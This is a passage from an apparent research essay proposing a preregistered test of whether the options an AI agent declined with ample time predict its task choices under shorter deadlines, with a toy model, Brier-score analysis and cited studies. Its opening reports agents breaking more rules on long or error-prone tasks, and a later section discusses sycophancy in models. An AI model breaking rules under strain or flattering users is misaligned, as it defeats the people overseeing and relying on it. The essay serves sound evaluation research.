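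In a preliminary experiment, Jiang and Tang lengthened the travel tasks to more than 50 steps, or made the tools unreliable, without adding any urgency. Agents broke more of the rules in both cases. An agent near a deadline has usually been working for a long time and has met some errors, so its late choices may differ from its early ones even if the deadline itself has no effect. An evaluator can isolate the deadline's effect by pausing a long run, copying it, and telling one copy that ten minutes remain and the other that four hours remain.

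## Do declined options predict what an agent will do under time pressure?

Suppose an agent has seven hours and a choice of two tasks. Task A is worth 10 points and takes six hours, and task B is worth 4 points and takes two. Unfinished work earns nothing. There isn't time for both, so A is the right choice. Two agents choose A, one after weighing B and declining it, the other without ever noticing B. Their actions look the same until the available time changes.

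| Hours available | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Finishes A, 10 points | Finishes A, 10 points |
| 3 | Switches to B, 4 points | Starts A, 0 points |
| 8 | Finishes both, 14 points | Finishes A, 10 points |

When an agent has ample time, a record of its actions shows only its first choice. If a shorter deadline rules that choice out, the agent's behaviour depends on which option it ranks next, whether that option meets its acceptance threshold, and whether it notices that the deadline has changed. Declined options provide evidence about the ranking and the threshold, so they should help an evaluator predict what the agent will do.

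Real agents differ in how much they compare options before choosing. In the shopping experiments, Cherep and colleagues found that some models chose a product after very little exploration, while others returned to pages they had already seen.

An agent's second choice when it has ample time is not always what it will choose when time is short. Suppose there is also a task C, worth 8 points and taking six hours. If the evaluator removes A from the seven-hour test, the first agent will choose C, but C doesn't fit into three hours either. The evaluator has to know how the agent ranks the options that still fit, and may have to remove several favourites in turn to find out.

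The second agent also has to make two mistakes to end up with nothing, overlooking B and starting a task it can't finish. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls it incoherent to choose actions that cannot have an effect by the deadline. An agent that realises A won't fit may look through the backlog again and find B.

Let c be the probability that an agent realises A no longer fits, s the probability that it finds B on a second look, and a the probability that it accepts B once it considers it. The chance of switching to B is then

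first agent: c × a

second agent: c × s × a

If c is 0.8, s is 0.25 and a is 1, the first agent switches in 80% of runs and the second in 20%. The difference, c × a × (1 − s), is how much it helps prediction to know whether the agent had weighed B. It is zero if agents ignore the clock (c = 0) or always search again successfully (s = 1).

This calculation assumes that the agent remembers B, which is true only if the deadline changes partway through a run. An agent that starts a new run with three hours doesn't remember what it declined in an earlier one. The earlier record then shows only that the model tends to notice tasks like B, which is weaker evidence.

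### Evidence from related predictions

No published study appears to have predicted agents' choices under a deadline from the options they declined, or the values they stated, when they had more time. Several studies have tested parts of the argument.

First choices reveal little about second choices. Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, asked 9,265 people to choose one of ten books, then removed that book and asked them to choose again. Among people who first chose the self-help book *Dopamine Detox*, 60% then chose one of the two other self-help books. A simple statistical model that used only first choices predicted 25%. A model that also used the text of customer reviews predicted 44%.

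The result supports the argument, but it also shows that an evaluator can recover some of the missing information from descriptions of the options, without knowing what anyone declined. The review-based model still made some wrong predictions, such as that people would switch from one fantasy book to a mystery, when most switched to another fantasy book.

*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) comes closest to testing a change from ample to short time, though in people. Its 102 participants divided money between themselves and someone else, sometimes with no time limit and sometimes within two seconds. Under time pressure, those who were generous without a limit became more generous and those who were selfish became more selfish, so preferences without a limit predicted the direction of the change.

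Chen and Krajbich found that time pressure widened the gap between generous and selfish people's choices. A standard model of decision-making, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, predicts a narrower gap because hurrying makes choices more random. Chen and Krajbich explain their result by adding to this model an initial leaning towards each person's usual choice. If an agent prefers B to another short task in 70% of unhurried runs, the model with this leaning predicts that it will choose B in more than 70% of runs under time pressure, while the standard model predicts less than 70%. Evaluators therefore have to specify which result they expect before they run the test.

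For language models, the nearest work is *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* by Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026). They trained a copy of a small reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to read one recorded run and forecast how often the original would repeat its answer in other runs, and how much its answer would change if part of the question were removed. The scores below are rank correlations between the forecasts and what happened.

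| Forecast | With the written reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same answer | 0.568 | 0.316 |
| Effect of removing part of the question | 0.723 | 0.714 |

The reasoning helped a lot with the first forecast but hardly at all with the second. The second result is discouraging, and it is the more relevant one because a new deadline also changes the input. But the model was answering questions about logic, mathematics and facts, and its reasoning may have contained few rejected alternatives that mattered.

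There is some evidence that stated values predict choices between tasks. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, the models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. They were more likely to choose the one they had rated higher, and when they chose the same task twice, its rating was 12 points higher on average. The models, which include GPT-4o, are old, and none of them had a deadline.

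*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) had less success predicting behavior with values taken from a different setting. Three models seemed to give a partner's payoff as much weight as their own in simple one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in games about shared resources. Estimates from one game were more useful for predicting behavior in another. An evaluator should therefore collect declined options from backlogs like those in the tight test, not from a questionnaire about priorities.

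### A test with registered predictions

In the test proposed here, the evaluator prepares several hundred backlogs, each with a long valuable task and some shorter ones, and gives the agent enough time for the long task. For each backlog, the evaluator records which tasks the agent opened, what it wrote about them, and what it chooses when the backlog is rerun without its first choice. The evaluator takes the agent's acceptance threshold from the improvement test. The evaluator also needs the agent's own time estimates, because an agent that expects a task to take four hours will decline it with three hours left.

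*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) offers a scheme for coding an agent's written reasoning. The scheme records how many candidate actions the agent considered, whether it rejected any, and on what basis, such as a predicted consequence or something it remembered. It also records whether the agent's action matches the last candidate it had not rejected or goes back to an earlier one. If an agent often goes back to candidates it has rejected, its written reasons would be a poor basis for predicting what it will do.

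Before any time-pressured runs on the test backlogs, the evaluator registers a probability for each task the agent might start, and should also register the forecasting method. Compiani and colleagues registered their sample size and exclusion rules but later changed their statistical model because another performed better. Such a change is reasonable when developing a method, but testing this claim requires a forecast that nobody can adjust afterwards.

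The tight runs should change only the number of hours. In PropensityBench, the wording and the stakes changed as well. Some runs should still leave enough time for A, to check that a shorter deadline has no effect when A is still the best choice. The surrounding software must also stay constant. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a prompt that instructs an agent to abandon its plan when the remaining budget is too low for another attempt. If only the tight runs used such a prompt, the prompt could explain the switch to B.

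### What the forecast has to beat

Evaluators should compare a forecast that uses declined options with the best available forecast that doesn't. The second forecast should use the deadline, the full task descriptions, and the agent's past actions. It would then account for A taking six hours and wouldn't simply predict A again. Both forecasts could also use the agent's general rate of switching, estimated from runs with tight deadlines on a separate set of backlogs.

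Past choices can help predict later ones, even without data on the rewards that followed. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) trained models to predict a series of choices among four options. When given the reward that followed each choice, a LLaMA model had an average error of 0.392 on a logarithmic scale. Without the rewards, its error was 0.475, still far below the 1.386 of random guessing. The paper warns that predicting that the last choice will be repeated can work well in such tasks.

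The rival predictor should also take into account which model the agent uses. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 trajectories and found stable patterns that belong to the underlying model, after accounting for the task and the software around it. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) offers another rival predictor for evaluators with access to a model's probabilities. It compares agents by how likely each one would be to take the actions in a shared set of recorded runs, so the agent being evaluated doesn't need to do any new runs.

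To score the forecasts, suppose the agent weighed B in half of the backlogs and showed no sign of noticing it in the other half. In the tight runs, it switches to B in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, as in the calculation above. A forecaster that can't tell the groups apart scores best by giving B a 50% chance every time.

| Forecast | Chance given to B | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
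| Past actions only | 50% in every backlog | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| With declined options | 80% or 20%, depending on the record | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 |

Using the declined options reduces the forecast error by 0.09 on average, or 36%. In a single backlog, the second forecast's error is 0.21 lower than the first's when the more likely outcome happens and 0.39 higher otherwise, so the reduction has a standard deviation of 0.24. With one tight run in each of 250 independent backlogs, the 95% margin of error for the average reduction is about 1.96 × 0.24 / √250 = 0.03.

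Repeated runs of one backlog aren't independent evidence, so Abels and colleagues kept all repetitions of a scenario together when they split their data into training and test sets. They also resampled whole scenarios to estimate uncertainty.

Another control would be to give the forecaster declined-option records from other backlogs. If those improved the forecast just as much, the gain would not depend on what the agent declined in the current backlog.

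### Why the prediction might fail

An agent may use a different decision rule when it has less time, as people did in the gambling experiments with a 15-second limit. The amount of reasoning can also matter. In one decision recorded in *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model rejected an observation in its fast mode but accepted it with low-effort thinking. This happened at both deadlines tested, so the difference came from the mode. This is one illustrative case, but an evaluator should keep the reasoning setting fixed. Three hours gives an agent plenty of time to compare a dozen reports, so a change of rule seems less likely than with a limit of seconds.

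Scarcity can change what an agent should prefer, even if it reasons perfectly. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* finds that the need to survive on limited resources can make agents more or less willing to take risks. If failing one task would end the run, an agent might sensibly prefer a safe task it had ranked third. The proposed test avoids this by giving unfinished work no points and no further penalty.

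Agents may form their preferences afresh each time they choose, in which case old rankings would not predict later choices. Their preferences can depend on which other options are available. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a preregistered test of a decision model called Jev, found that every added option shifted the odds between the correct answer and a rival. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect but made the model less accurate.

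*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar pattern in survey answers. In its example, a model gives "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. When an unpopular third answer is removed, these become 75% and 15%. The odds fall from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1, but the order stays the same. If the order holds, a prediction about which task an agent will choose can still be right after a large change in the odds. An evaluator can check this by removing A and measuring how often two short tasks change order.

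When an agent calculates its choice afresh and does it well, its declined options may be accurate but add nothing to the prediction. An agent that always finds every task and picks the best one that fits will choose B with three hours left, and anyone who knows the tasks' values and durations can predict that. The method can improve predictions only for agents that overlook tasks or have priorities of their own.

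Asking about declined options may also change what the agent does next. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' stated intentions with their behaviour. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's views). When they were in separate conversations, nine of the models no longer showed a significant positive correlation. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, apparently because the models had been following their own earlier answers. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

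If an agent writes that B is its second choice and then loses four hours of its remaining time in the same conversation, writing that note may cause the switch to B that it seems to predict. The evaluator should therefore ask about choices in some copies of the conversation and run the time-pressure test in others that contain no questions. The contract experiment has the same weakness, since models gave their chance of success and their decision in one reply.

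Finally, agents may ignore how much time they have left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite earlier work in which agents kept failing even when they had timestamps, so displaying the time may not be enough. To estimate c, the evaluator can ask a separate copy of the agent whether A still fits in the remaining time. If the copy correctly answers that it doesn't and the original starts A anyway, the original had the information and didn't use it.

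### What would refute the claim

Before the test, the evaluator should set the smallest improvement in prediction that would matter, such as a 0.03 reduction in the Brier score. The claim that declined options help predict choices under time pressure would be refuted for the agents tested if they changed their choices under the shorter deadline but the 95% interval for the improvement from using declined options lay entirely below 0.03. If the interval was wide enough to include both zero and 0.09, the test would not refute the claim, and the evaluator would need more backlogs.

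An agent that starts A at every deadline would also be a counterexample. A forecaster that saw only the agent's past actions would soon learn to predict A every time, so even a perfect record of what the agent had declined couldn't improve its predictions.
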